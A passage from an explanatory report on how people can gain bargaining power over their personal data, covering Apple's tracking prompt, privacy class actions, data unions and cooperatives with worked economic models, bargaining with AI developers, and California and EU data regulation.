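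Apple could make apps ask users for permission to track them because it can remove apps that break its rules from the App Store. Each user still decides alone, but every user sees the prompt and can refuse with one tap. Industry estimates of the share who agree to tracking range from about a quarter to nearly half. Meta, which had campaigned against the prompt, expected it to cost the company about $10 billion in 2022, or around 8 percent of that year's revenue. That loss would be far larger than any caused by a data strike. The damage did not last, as Meta's revenue rose from $117 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2025.

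Apple's prompt made tracking harder but did not stop it. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (*Goodbye Tracking?*, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced the prompt. The newer versions contained about as much tracking software as the older ones. They could no longer read the advertising identifier without permission, but many still sent out other details about the phone, and a few combined these into a substitute identifier.

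There is some evidence that users benefited. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bian, Pagel and colleagues compared American postcode areas with different shares of iPhone users. After the change, areas where that share was 10 percent higher had about 3 percent fewer complaints of financial fraud. The link is plausible, because fraudsters can use leaked data to choose and deceive victims. But iPhone owners differ from other people in income and age, which makes the cause less certain.

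Apple had a commercial reason to introduce the tracking prompt, because it sells advertisements in the App Store. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's share of the app downloads that came from advertisements had risen from 17 to 58 percent in six months. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that Apple had made consent needlessly complicated for other companies' apps and treated its own more leniently.

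Apple also earns money from its users' searches. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The two companies negotiated over access to users, but iPhone owners received no direct share of the money. Apple may have passed some of it on through cheaper or better phones, but nothing required it to. A company that both represents users and profits from them will protect them best where doing so suits its business.

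### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted for whom | Source of leverage | Money for the people in the data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | Unions for employees, an ombudsman for customers | A judge had to approve the sale | None for the data itself | Sensitive records excluded, independent check, no re-identification |
| Character.AI | 42 attorneys general for users | Objections in bankruptcy court | No direct share of the sale price | Under-18s' data not transferred |
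| Anthropic's pirated books | Class lawyers for copyright owners | Fixed damages per registered work | About $3,100 per book before fees | Pirated files destroyed |
| Google's app tracking | Class lawyers for 98 million users | A jury trial | $4.34 each before fees and any appeal | None from the jury |
| Google's private browsing | Class lawyers for Chrome users | The threat of a trial | None for the class | Old records deleted or de-identified, some cookies blocked |
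| Facebook's face recognition | Class lawyers for Illinois users | Fixed damages under state law | About $400 per claimant | Face recognition off by default |
| Gormsen v Meta | One academic for 45 million users | A collective competition claim | About £45 each claimed | None so far |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Apple for iPhone owners | Control of the App Store | None | Apps must ask before tracking |

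People received substantial money only where a law set the damages for each violation in advance. Other representatives mostly won limits on how companies could use the data, which often cost the companies little. This fits the theory of bargaining power, since a company facing up to $72 billion in damages had far more to lose than one facing a few months' delay.

But these eight cases are a poor sample, because they are known through someone suing, objecting or announcing a policy. A private sale of office emails that nobody challenged leaves no court file, and neither does a quiet agreement that treated staff well. Most of the cases are American, and several were still open in late 2026.

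Spirit's flight attendants also had several sources of leverage at once: an established union, a right to be heard, a judge who had to approve the sale, and support from Congress. Nobody can tell from one case whether the union or the politicians would have succeeded alone. It is also unclear what Google would have agreed to if nobody had objected, since the ombudsman or the judge might have asked for some of the same protections.

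The class actions paid people for past breaches of the law, so their amounts don't show what the same people could charge for lawful use of their data. The flight attendants' union came closest to negotiating a sale in advance, but it did not ask for a share of the price.

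## Data unions, trusts and cooperatives

Spirit's flight attendants already had a union when the airline put its records up for sale. Most data sellers have no union, and reformers have proposed several kinds of organisation to represent them. The best-known argument for these organisations starts from the claim that producing data is a form of work.

### Data as labour

In 2013 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed that internet companies pay people for their posts and other contributions to online culture. Lanier and a group of economists later restated the idea in economic terms in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2017). They object that companies treat data as capital they have created by watching people, when it is at least partly the product of users' labour. As a result, users have little reason to supply better data, and the gains go to a few companies.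 Those companies profit from free data and are unlikely to start paying for it unprompted. Users therefore need *countervailing power* to offset the companies' market power as buyers, which could come from competition, regulation or a labour movement for data.

The economist Glen Weyl, one of that group, and the law professor Eric Posner brought the idea to a wider public in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. Posner's *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor* compares users to amateurs playing softball in a park. Spectators enjoy the game but would be surprised if a player asked them for money, even though professionals are paid to play. Posner argues that custom can hold down pay much as a shortage of employers can, and calls this a "cultural monopsony". Housework is an older example, since husbands benefited from it for generations without thinking they should pay for it.

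Posner also expects companies to get better data if they pay for specific contributions. That seems right for tasks that require care, such as labelling a photograph. But a phone records its owner's location equally well whether or not a company pays for the data, and a fee for each record would give some people a reason to fake them.

### Is using a website really work?

Many people find it odd to call generating data labour. We usually expect work to take effort and to have priority over other things. Someone might miss a family dinner to meet a deadline, but not to generate data for a search engine. If pay is a reward for effort, most users have a weak claim to it.

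A better argument for treating data as labour rests on bargaining power rather than effort. Labour law exists largely because workers are in a weak position. Nearly everyone has to sell their labour, and an employer can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job. No contract can list every task in advance, so the employer decides many of them later. Data sellers face much the same conditions. Almost everyone uses online services, a platform loses little when one person leaves, and its terms allow it to find new uses for old data. The law could therefore let users bargain together even if nobody regards using these services as work.

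Some economists would rather treat users as investors who supply data the way shareholders supply money. But the law protects investors mainly by making companies disclose information. Shareholders can sell their shares if they learn that a company is badly run, but knowing what a platform does with data doesn't let users change its terms.

The comparison with labour has limits too. A long strike hurts workers because they need their wages to live, while hardly anyone lives on income from data. But a platform can keep using the data it already has if users withhold new data.

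### Should anyone be able to sell their privacy?

A more serious objection is that privacy is a right and nobody should be able to sell it. In 2017 the European Data Protection Supervisor compared the market for personal data to the market for human organs, arguing that the law should not endorse a market just because it exists. One worry is that a family behind on its rent may not feel free to turn down $20 a month, while a well-off household easily can.

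Posner draws the opposite lesson from markets in the body. Fertility clinics and agencies expect women to donate eggs for little more than their expenses, then make money from the eggs, which Posner regards as another cultural monopsony. Similarly, a ban on paying users for their data would not stop companies from collecting it, so users would lose as much privacy as before without being paid. A representative also does not have to sell users' data. The flight attendants' union, for example, bargained only for limits on data use.

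*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) takes a position between the two. It supports data cooperatives and unions, and trials of *data dividends*, which pay people part of the income from their data, as long as the payments add to legal protections and don't replace them. Unions already work this way under employment law, since they can negotiate wages above the legal minimum but can't give up their members' right to a fire exit in exchange for higher pay. This seems the most workable answer, although lawmakers would still have to decide which data nobody may sell. They might include medical records, but few people would want them to ban supermarket loyalty cards.

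### Who decides, and who gets the money

People often use the terms data union, data trust and data cooperative interchangeably. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes them by ownership and control. A data union concentrates on negotiating with outside companies. Members of a data cooperative own the organisation and decide together how to use their pooled data. In a data trust, trustees manage the data for a group of beneficiaries, under the rules of its founding document, the trust deed.

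| | Who decides | Duty to the people in the data | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data union | Negotiators, within limits set by members | Depends on the union's rules and local law | To members, after costs |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Managers must act in members' interests | Into services, research or a share of any surplus |
| Data trust | Trustees | Legal duty to act for the beneficiaries | Wherever the trust deed directs |

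One organisation can combine these features, since a cooperative can negotiate with companies and a union can ask trustees to hold its data. The name alone is a poor guide to who controls the organisation. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, set up its own data trust to manage patients' records, and Cong and Mayer point out that a platform could own one too. Prospective members therefore have reason to check who can dismiss the managers.

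### How a negotiation might go

Suppose 50,000 people who wear sleep-tracking watches form a data union. When they join, each signs a mandate that lets the union license a year of their sleep records for medical research, but not for insurance or advertising. Members then download their records from the watchmaker and upload them to a database the union controls.

A company developing a treatment for insomnia wants to use the records. The union lets it test 500 of them, enough to judge their quality but too few to make the rest unnecessary. The company offers $220,000, or $4.40 per member.

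The union has surveyed its members and knows they want at least $4 each for the loss of privacy, or $200,000 in total. It also knows that the company could instead recruit 5,000 volunteers at $100 each, for $500,000. A deal therefore creates a gain of $300,000, and the company's offer would give members only $20,000 of it. The union refuses, and the two sides eventually agree on $350,000, which splits the gain equally. After $50,000 in costs, each member receives $6.

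The contract lets an independent auditor inspect the company's logs to see who used the records and why, and it requires the company to delete its copy after a year. The union has also added records for a few invented sleepers to the data. If one turns up in an insurer's files, the union will know that someone has passed the records on.

The union's refusal to sell is the step most likely to fail, because the watchmaker holds the same records. If the watchmaker's terms allow it to sell them for $150,000, the buyer has no reason to pay the union the $200,000 its members need. For refusal to work, members would first need a way to stop the watchmaker from selling.

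### How a union could change the amount of data collected

A union could change how much data platforms collect, as well as raise the price. In Cong and Mayer's model, platforms can collect too little data or too much, and a union can correct either problem by paying or charging its members for each unit they share. Membership fees fund the payments, so the union needs nothing from the platforms.

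Let *c* be the privacy a user loses with each unit of data, φ (phi) the improvement that a unit brings to the service, and λ (lambda) a measure of how quickly the platform's cost rises as it collects more. If the platforms are evenly matched and 6*c* is less than 7φ, the union encourages as much collection as the model allows, by setting

reward = 2λ + c − φ/3

When *c* is 0.1 and the other two values are 1, the reward is about 1.77 per unit. A member who receives it is willing to pay the platform up to 1.67 for each unit the platform collects. In effect, the union has organised users to subsidise the platforms, which is not what most campaigners intend. Users do it because each user's data improves the service for the others, and no user would pay for that improvement individually.

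When one platform is far ahead, the union charges members for sharing data. The leader then collects less data, so its rival stays competitive and holds down later prices, although users miss some improvements to the service.

Cong and Mayer also describe a version in which a trust takes all the users' data, sells it to both platforms at one price and divides the proceeds equally. Neither platform may buy more data than its own service has produced, because otherwise each would leave the expense of collecting data to the other. If the platforms are evenly matched, they collect as much data as they would under the union, and users are just as well off.

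The union always helps users in this model, but this follows partly from the model's assumptions. The union's only aim is to make users better off, and it can leave everything unchanged by setting the reward to zero, so users can't do worse than they would without it. It also has to know *c*, φ and λ, and commit to a reward before the platforms set their prices. With a single reward for both platforms, it can't always encourage collection at one while restraining it at the other.

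The main version of the model assumes that every user belongs to the union. Cong and Mayer find that people may also join voluntarily, provided platforms can recognise members and are allowed to pay non-members less for their data. A real platform might prefer to reward people for staying out.

### Why a union might help even in a competitive market

Much of the theory attributes low prices to overlap between people's data or to a dominant buyer. Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024), in *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, model a market with neither. One person's record contains no information about anyone else, and the platform has to accept the market price for data. The market can still fail because the platform groups people together when it uses their records.

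In the online marketplace example, ten buyers would pay $1 for a product and thirty would pay $2. Now suppose buyers own their records, and the marketplace can deal only with those who sell their records to it. Anyone who stays away gets 60 cents' worth of benefit elsewhere. Each dollar buyers save is worth 50 cents to the marketplace. The figures below apply the paper's two-type example to this case.

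The best outcome is for all ten of the $1 buyers and ten of the $2 buyers to join. The seller then charges the whole group $1, and the ten $2 buyers save a dollar each. Together with the marketplace's benefit, the total gain is $15, more than the $12 the twenty people give up by joining.

People who decide separately whether to join the marketplace never reach that outcome. A buyer willing to pay only $1 saves nothing by joining, and the marketplace would pay at most 50 cents for the record, so that buyer stays away. Without any $1 buyers, the seller charges $2, and the other buyers have no reason to join either.

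A union can solve this by deciding for everyone. It sells twenty records to the marketplace for $5, their full value to the marketplace, and collects 25 cents from each of the ten people who save a dollar. With the combined $7.50, it pays 75 cents to each of the $1 buyers. All twenty people end up with 75 cents instead of 60.

Too many people can also join. If staying away were worth only 20 cents, all thirty of the $2 buyers would sell their records for a chance at one of the ten bargains, because a one-in-three chance of saving a dollar is worth 33 cents. But twenty of them add nothing by selling and together give up $4. A union would sell only ten of their records.

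The problem arises only when the platform cares at least as much about buyers as about the seller. A platform that favours the seller reveals what each buyer would pay, so buyers save nothing and can't affect one another's savings.

The result also depends on the assumptions that the union chooses whose records to sell, that it takes the platform's entire gain, and that members whose records it doesn't sell can still use their alternative. Galperti and colleagues call this last assumption critical. In practice, a union that demanded exclusive rights to members' data might violate it.

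Above all, the union must be loyal to its members. If it worked for the marketplace, it would still sell the same twenty records, because that makes the total gain as large as possible. But it would pay members only enough to make up for what they lose by joining, and the marketplace would keep all $3 of the gain. Economists would call this outcome efficient, even though members would be no better off than if they hadn't joined.

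In a newer model by Dai and colleagues, an intermediary negotiates with an AI developer for all creators and passes on everything it earns. The economists set the intermediary's bargaining power as a number between 0 and 1. Models like these show what a strong representative could achieve, but not how it would gain that bargaining power.

### A mediator that removes what one record reveals about another

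A union can also protect people by changing the data before selling it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that users give their records to a trusted mediator, which removes anything that reveals information about people who don't want to sell.

Suppose the first of the two sisters with a correlation of 0.9 wants to sell her data but the second doesn't. For two people, the method amounts to subtracting 0.9 times the second sister's record from the first's. The result contains no information about the second sister's type, because the subtraction removes whatever the two types have in common. The platform buys this altered record and pays the first sister for all the privacy she loses. If the second sister has a v of 3, she avoids a loss of about 1.2.

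The mediator can't do this without the second sister's record. The person who cares most about privacy has to hand over her data to protect it, so the scheme needs a mediator whom even the most cautious people trust. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge they don't address how to find one.

The scheme can also destroy more information than they suggest. They state that the platform learns as much about people who sell as it did before, but this can't be true when people are very similar. The second sister's type accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the first's. A record that reveals nothing about the second sister can therefore explain at most 19 percent of the variation in the first sister's type, whereas her original record explains 50 percent. Their formula gives only about 2 percent, so the first sister has hardly anything left to sell, although the second is fully protected.

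That is still a good trade when the second sister's loss is large, but a bad one if the first doesn't mind sharing at all and the second has a v of 2. In that case, society gains about 0.10 from the first sister's sale without the mediator and only about 0.02 with it. The method looks more useful for people who have a little in common than for close relatives. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a simpler version that removes only what groups of users have in common. They also suggest letting people forbid a company to use other people's data to target them. This would avoid giving the mediator everyone's records but would be hard to check.

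### What the real organisations have achieved

Organisations that pool data have existed for more than a decade, but none has become the bargaining partner of a large platform.

Researchers in Zurich and Bern founded MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, in 2015. People keep copies of their health records in an account and decide which research projects may use them. Thousands have taken part through apps, including one for recording pollen allergies. MIDATA chose not to pay people for data because money might tempt them to share more than they otherwise would. It puts any surplus back into its work. Jia and colleagues still cited it in January 2026 as an example of members pooling data for shared benefit. MIDATA shows that people will share sensitive records with an organisation they control, but we can learn little from it about how much a union could charge.

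Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, came closer to being a business. Its free app recorded drivers' time, mileage and pay from services such as Uber and DoorDash. Drivers could see which service paid best in their area and, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data*, how their results compared with other drivers'. The DRK Foundation describes the cooperative's plan to sell the pooled data to local and state governments for transport planning and policy. App users could become members, eligible for a share of the profits and a seat on the board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave the cooperative a grant.

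By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory described Driver's Seat as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and struggling to find funding and compete for market share. It listed ten members, so either very few of the app's users had joined or the entry counted only the people running it. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) reports that by September 2024 Driver's Seat had moved under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project that investigates how such services treat workers. Its tools continued after its plan to support itself by selling data had ended.

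Streamr, which raised about $30 million by selling digital tokens in 2017, provides software for data unions that pay members in tokens. The best known of these unions is Swash, a browser extension that pays people for records of their web use and reported tens of thousands of users by 2021. Automatic token payments make it cheaper to send very small sums, but members bear the risk that the token loses value. Cong and Mayer named Streamr in 2023 as one attempt at a data union. It is unclear how many members its data unions were still paying in 2026.

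The Dutch Datavakbond, formed in 2018, came closest to a trade union in its aim of bargaining with companies such as Facebook and Google. It is not known to have won a contract with either.

| Organisation | Founded | Size | What members get | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA | 2015 | Thousands of app users | Control over research use, no payment | Cited as an example in January 2026 |
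| Streamr's data unions | 2017 | Tens of thousands at Swash in 2021 | Tokens | Unclear in 2026 |
| Datavakbond | 2018 | Unclear | No known payment | No known deal with a large platform |
| Driver's Seat | 2019 | Ten members listed in 2024 | Analysis of earnings, a share of any profit | Part of a research project by September 2024 |

### Why data unions stay small

A new union needs many members to interest a buyer, but it has little to offer members until it has a buyer. The small sums available from advertising make recruiting even harder. Suppose a union persuaded Meta to pay each member $2.33 a year, a tenth of Meta's 2025 operating profit per user, and kept 10 percent of that for itself. To cover costs of $2 million a year, the union would need about 8.6 million members, and each would receive $2.10 a year, too little for most people to bother reading a contract.

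Unions can offer members benefits other than cash. Driver's Seat gave drivers information that could raise their earnings by far more than their data would sell for. But the app was free to everyone, so drivers didn't have to join the cooperative to get its most valuable benefit. The app also had to compete with commercial trackers such as Gridwise and Stride.

*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) simulated a data market with and without a platform that matched buyers and sellers. The platform made no significant difference to the number of trades, the amount of data traded, either side's gains or total welfare. It seemed to help a few pairs complete large deals, but losses elsewhere cancelled out the benefit. The result suggests that bringing buyers and sellers together is not enough, but it doesn't test data unions, because the simulated platform didn't bargain for anyone or withhold data.

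A successful union can hurt people who don't belong to it. If the first sister, with a v of 0.5, has a skilled negotiator, she might get as much as 0.90 for her record, but her sister still loses 1.2. A negotiator loyal to the first sister would make the sale anyway, because it has no duty to the second. Cong and Mayer avoid this problem by assuming that everyone joins. A real union would need rules to protect outsiders, such as the mediator's method or a ban on using the data to draw conclusions about nonmembers.

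Managers' interests can also differ from those of members. Suppose a sale brings in $8 per member, costs each member $10 in lost privacy and earns the manager a 10 percent commission. The manager makes 80 cents per member by selling and nothing by refusing, even though members would be better off without the sale. Cong and Mayer note that a small group of users typically governs a data pool and may have different aims from the other users.

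Shared ownership doesn't prevent poor management. Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, reports that mismanagement, broken promises and power struggles were breaking up The Drivers Cooperative, a New York taxi service owned by its drivers. A data union would be even harder for members to supervise, because drivers notice when their pay falls, whereas few people can tell whether someone has sold their location history too cheaply. Fixed salaries for managers, published contracts and the right to leave with one's data would help.

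### Bargaining with AI developers

AI developers may be easier for a union to approach than advertising platforms, because they buy data openly and some of the data they want is scarce. In a 2025 paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and online communities form organisations to negotiate with developers over what they may do with the material, what they must report and what they will pay later.

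Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more unit, which for information is almost zero. Societies have kept people producing information anyway by granting copyright, paying for research, allowing secrets and tolerating some monopolies. AI weakens copyright in particular, because it can easily extract the useful content of a text without copying the words. For example, a chatbot can report the findings of a six-month newspaper investigation within minutes. Publishers may respond by doing less of this work or by keeping it hidden.

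Vincent and colleagues also fear that the gains will go to whoever has the most money to act on information, and that wealth and control could end up with very few people or even a single AI system. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity". This outcome depends on many uncertain steps, and they present it as a possibility to guard against. The case for bargaining does not rely on it, because writers could reasonably want a share of licence fees even if many developers compete.

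They consider two other ways to limit this concentration of power. Governments could regulate AI directly, but the companies have political influence and rules differ between countries. Developers could publish their models for anyone to use, but the people with the most computing power and capital would still benefit most. A trusted intermediary could release information to chosen users on agreed terms, rather than keeping it private or making it available to everyone.

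Vincent and colleagues propose that data producers pool their data and close off ways for developers to get it without negotiating. Researchers would improve estimates of how much a dataset adds to a model, so that both sides can judge an offer, and designers would build tools that let people control where their data goes. Vincent and colleagues also ask AI safety groups for money and advocacy, and large technology companies for support. The companies' incentive would be better data with a known origin. That may persuade a developer that needs new medical records, but probably not one satisfied with scraped data.

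One of the more promising ideas for data unions is to start with data that nobody has collected yet, such as signals from brain implants or detailed genetic and health tracking. A developer could not fall back on an old copy during a dispute, as it can with forum posts.

Vincent and colleagues admit that data producers could become too powerful and form a "labor cartel". High fees might also protect the largest developers, which could afford them when start-ups could not. They suggest that intermediaries might release some data free to everyone except the market leaders.

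RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two pilots that the foundation has worked on. One of the paper's three authors works there. In the first pilot, RadicalxChange helped the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst and the Serpentine gallery in London design a trusted intermediary that looks after recordings of British choirs and decides how AI developers may train on them. In the second, it is working with the OpenMined Foundation to build a tool that would let news organisations, or a body representing many of them, control who may train AI on their articles. The choir pilot shows that lawyers can write workable rules for a small group with a shared purpose, but neither pilot has yet shown that an intermediary can get a large developer to pay more.

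Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* have come closer to that. They receive 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to union leverage and call it a notable exception. Like the flight attendants, the journalists didn't have to build an organisation first. They also had to persuade only their own employer, which already had a contract with the developer.

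Competing newspapers or freelance writers who agreed on a common price would risk breaking antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues think this may be the most basic obstacle, because producers who fear a lawsuit may not organise at all. They want regulators to say in advance which kinds of joint bargaining are legal.

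## What regulation can do when no one bargains for users

Legislators could allow users to bargain together, but most laws on personal data give each person rights against companies and leave people to use those rights alone. Some laws let an agent act for many people, and others forbid certain uses of data even if users agree to them. Economists have also proposed taxes on data.

Data sellers may get too little money, may be unable to act together, or may suffer from someone else's sale. A law that solves one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

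### Rights that people use one at a time

Under the GDPR, people can refuse consent, ask a company for a copy of their data, have it erased, or take it to a competitor. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) grants similar rights but allows more collection. Economides and Lianos (2020), in *Antitrust and Restrictions on Privacy in the Digital Economy*, point out that a company needs no legal ground to collect data under the CCPA, and that people can opt out only of the data's sale or sharing. Opting out lets a Californian stop a shop from selling their purchase history to a broker, but not from recording it.

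None of these rights gives users a say in the price. Economides and Lianos argue that privacy law overlooks a fault in the market. A dominant platform makes handing over data a condition of using its service, so it pays users nothing for their data. Their model describes each user by what the service is worth to them, what their data is worth to the platform, and what they lose by giving it up.

Suppose search is worth $10 a year to someone who loses $4 by giving up data that is worth $6 to Google. This person searches and gets nothing for the data. Someone else would lose $12 by giving up their data, so they stop searching, even though they would have paid up to $10 to search without being tracked. A right to search without handing over data would let the second person search again. The first could now sell the data, but Google knows enough about its users to guess the least that each would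 accept. It would offer about $4 and keep the $2 difference.

A privacy right also covers only the record of the person who uses it. The sister who cares more about privacy can refuse consent and have her record erased, but she still loses privacy when the other sister sells. If everyone like her refused, the platform would learn much less, but privacy law gives her no way to organize such a refusal.

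Companies may also recover the cost of privacy rules from users. In Cong and Mayer's model, laws such as GDPR and the CCPA have no material effect because platforms pass the costs on through the price of the service. For example, if a platform has to pay each user $3 for data, it can charge $3 more for the service, leaving the user no better off.

That is most plausible for a subscription, which already has a price to raise. The owner of a free service would have to introduce a fee, show more advertisements or spend less on the service, and might lose users by doing so. GDPR also reduced data collection on the travel sites that Aridor and colleagues studied. The model is more convincing as a warning that a right to payment is worth little if the company that pays can also set the price of the service.

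Laws that make platforms share data with competitors weaken the leading platform's advantage, but in Cong and Mayer's model, platforms invest less in data they can't keep to themselves, so there may be less to share. Letting platforms sell data to one another is no better, because the stronger platform buys from the weaker one and then faces less competition.

Galperti and colleagues show that giving people control can even lower welfare. Suppose that in the online marketplace where ten buyers would pay up to $1 and thirty up to $2, each $1 buyer who joins gives up benefits worth 60 cents elsewhere, and each $2 buyer gives up benefits worth 10 cents. Each dollar that buyers save is again worth 50 cents to the marketplace.

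If the marketplace takes everyone's records without asking, it can arrange for ten of the $2 buyers to save a dollar each. Those savings and the marketplace's own benefit of $5 total $15. If people own their records, the $1 buyers stay away, and the others then have nothing to gain by joining. Nobody trades, and all forty people keep what they had elsewhere, worth $9 in total.

This doesn't make it fair for the marketplace to take the records. The ten $1 buyers lose $6 between them, and all the savings go to other people. But the example shows that a right to refuse can destroy value when nobody can pay the people whose participation helps others.

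Small companies seem to bear much of the burden of such laws. Fallah and colleagues cite studies finding that the number of new apps fell by half after GDPR and that the regulation raised the cost of data by 20 percent on average, with the largest distortions at the smallest firms. A count of apps is a crude measure of harm, since some of the missing apps may have depended on data that users didn't know they were giving. But a law that drives out small services can leave users more dependent on large ones.

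### Rights that an agent can use for many people

Hardly anyone has time to write to several hundred data brokers. The CCPA lets a person appoint an *authorised agent* to send requests to companies. The rule, as reproduced in Prighter's *Authorized Agents*, lets a company ask for proof that the person signed a permission. The company may also require the person to prove their identity or confirm the permission directly. An agent with a power of attorney avoids these checks, but the company can't require a power of attorney.

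The checks protect people from impostors who want to see or erase their records. They also mean that someone who hires an agent may still hear from every company on the list. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that runs an app for sending such requests, has asked the state to make agents' work easier. Companies complain that agents' requests often fail to identify the consumer, the right being exercised or the evidence of permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules*. Industry groups want minimum standards for agents. Both complaints seem reasonable, and a standard form that every company had to accept would address much of both.

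The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) asked the public what makes privacy rights hard to use, and listed agents as one possible difficulty. Its work on new rules was still preliminary in November 2026, according to its *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026).

California has made agents almost unnecessary for dealing with data brokers. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to send one deletion request to all registered brokers, which number more than 650 according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). After the state confirms that a person lives in California, they enter details such as a phone number and email address, which DROP turns into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so they learn who made a request only if they already hold that person's data. Since August,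 they have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They must also delete conclusions they have drawn about a person's income or beliefs, as JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains.

Before DROP, few people used their rights against most brokers. About 570 brokers were on California's register in May 2026. Of these, 145 reported no deletion requests in 2024, and another 130 reported fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). By early October 2026, more than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP. At least one broker had deleted data on 99 percent of them, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70 percent.

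The privacy chief of the data broker Adstra told Bloomberg Government that regulators misunderstand what consumers want, and doubted that young people would use DROP. The jump in requests suggests that the effort of making them had put many people off. Still, only about 1.6 percent of California's internet users had signed up, based on a figure of about 35 million users that PPC Land reports from a CalPrivacy board meeting.

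Recruiting them was also expensive. The state spent $7.9 million on a publicity campaign with advertisements in airports, stalls at farmers' markets and brochures in laundromats. That is about $14 for each person who had signed up by October, and the cost per extra sign-up must have been higher, since some people would have signed up without the campaign. A data union that hoped to win its members $2 a year could not afford to recruit them this way.

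DROP solves part of the coordination problem, because one request reaches companies the person has never heard of. But it only handles deletion, and CalPrivacy has no authority to bargain on behalf of half a million people by offering to let brokers keep some data in return for better terms. Brokers may also keep information that comes from public records or that people gave them directly. The law doesn't cover what Google or Meta learns from its own users. A broker that deletes one person's record can still use its data on millions of similar people to make guesses about that person's neighbourhood or age group.

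Brokers also have to be honest for this to work. They must tell the state whether they sold data to governments, the police or developers of generative AI, among others. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reports that some have given false information, which carries a fine of $200 a day. A broker that registered late agreed to pay $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. A large broker could easily treat that as a cost of doing business, although the fines could grow quickly if it ignored thousands of deletion requests.

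A browser can act as a simpler kind of agent by automatically telling each website that the user refuses the sale of their data. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would expressly recognise one such signal, the Global Privacy Control. Websites would have to obey it before starting any tracking that supplies data for sale, even for visitors they know only by a pseudonym. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. California can make companies comply, unlike the engineers who wrote the cookie standard in 1997, but users still have to switch the signal on.

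The European Union has tried to encourage organisations that could bargain for people. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires data intermediaries to register and to stay neutral. An intermediary may not use the data it handles for its own purposes, must keep this business in a separate legal entity, and must act in the best interests of any individuals it serves. The Act also recognises data cooperatives, which may negotiate terms for their members before the members consent.

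However, a European cooperative can't bind its members, because each person holds their own GDPR rights and can't waive them. After agreeing a price, the cooperative still needs each member's consent. If it calls a boycott, it can't stop members from accepting a platform's offer. The Act also doesn't require platforms to negotiate.

By 2025, only a few dozen intermediaries had registered in the EU, and many served businesses. The neutrality rules make it safer to trust an intermediary but harder to run one at a profit, because they rule out most ways of earning money from data except fees. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary and letting one company run both an intermediary and other businesses, provided it kept them separate. The change might attract more companies, but it would not address the lack of willing buyers, and it would give intermediaries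 more opportunity to favour their own interests over those of the people they serve.

### Limits that users cannot sign away

A law can also set terms that companies must respect whatever users agree to, much as a minimum wage applies to someone who would work for less. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this in part. It bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent, and requires them to offer anyone who refuses an equivalent service that uses less data. Users who click "agree" give up the first protection but not the second, because the platform must provide the alternative whether or not anyone asks for it.

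In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram or pay €9.99 a month, and more on a phone, for an ad-free version. Critics called this "pay or be tracked". Meta relied on a ruling that July by the EU's highest court, which said that a platform could offer an alternative to users who refused consent, and charge an appropriate fee for it if necessary.

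Meta could reasonably argue that newspapers charge readers who don't want advertisements, and that a social network also has to pay its staff. But its fee came to about €120 a year, more than twice what Meta earned from an average user worldwide in 2025, although Europeans bring in more than the average. The fee removed all advertisements, though users hardly seem to mind them, judging by the Facebook study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues. Someone who was happy to see advertisements but didn't want to be tracked had to pay to remove both or accept both.

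In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta had broken the law by not offering a free version that used less data, and fined it €200 million. Meta had by then lowered the fee and introduced a free version whose advertisements were less personalised. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give Europeans a clearer choice between full and reduced personalisation from January 2026. A representative might well have asked for this choice, and the Commission got it for everyone without having to recruit members. But users received no money, and the negotiations took more than two years.

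Some limits apply even when the user consents. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target advertisements. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data since October 2025. Unlike an individual right, a ban on sales can protect the cautious sister, because it also stops her sister from selling.

Legislators in Washington State want a similar limit for records of people's work. Their Worker Data Privacy Act would restrict employers from selling or transferring workers' data to train AI, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). It would also cover de-identified records, so an employer couldn't make a sale like Spirit's even on the terms that the flight attendants' union accepted. Mary Fosse, the bill's sponsor, said that employers can now treat messages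 "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". Supporters point out that most workers have no union to object for them.

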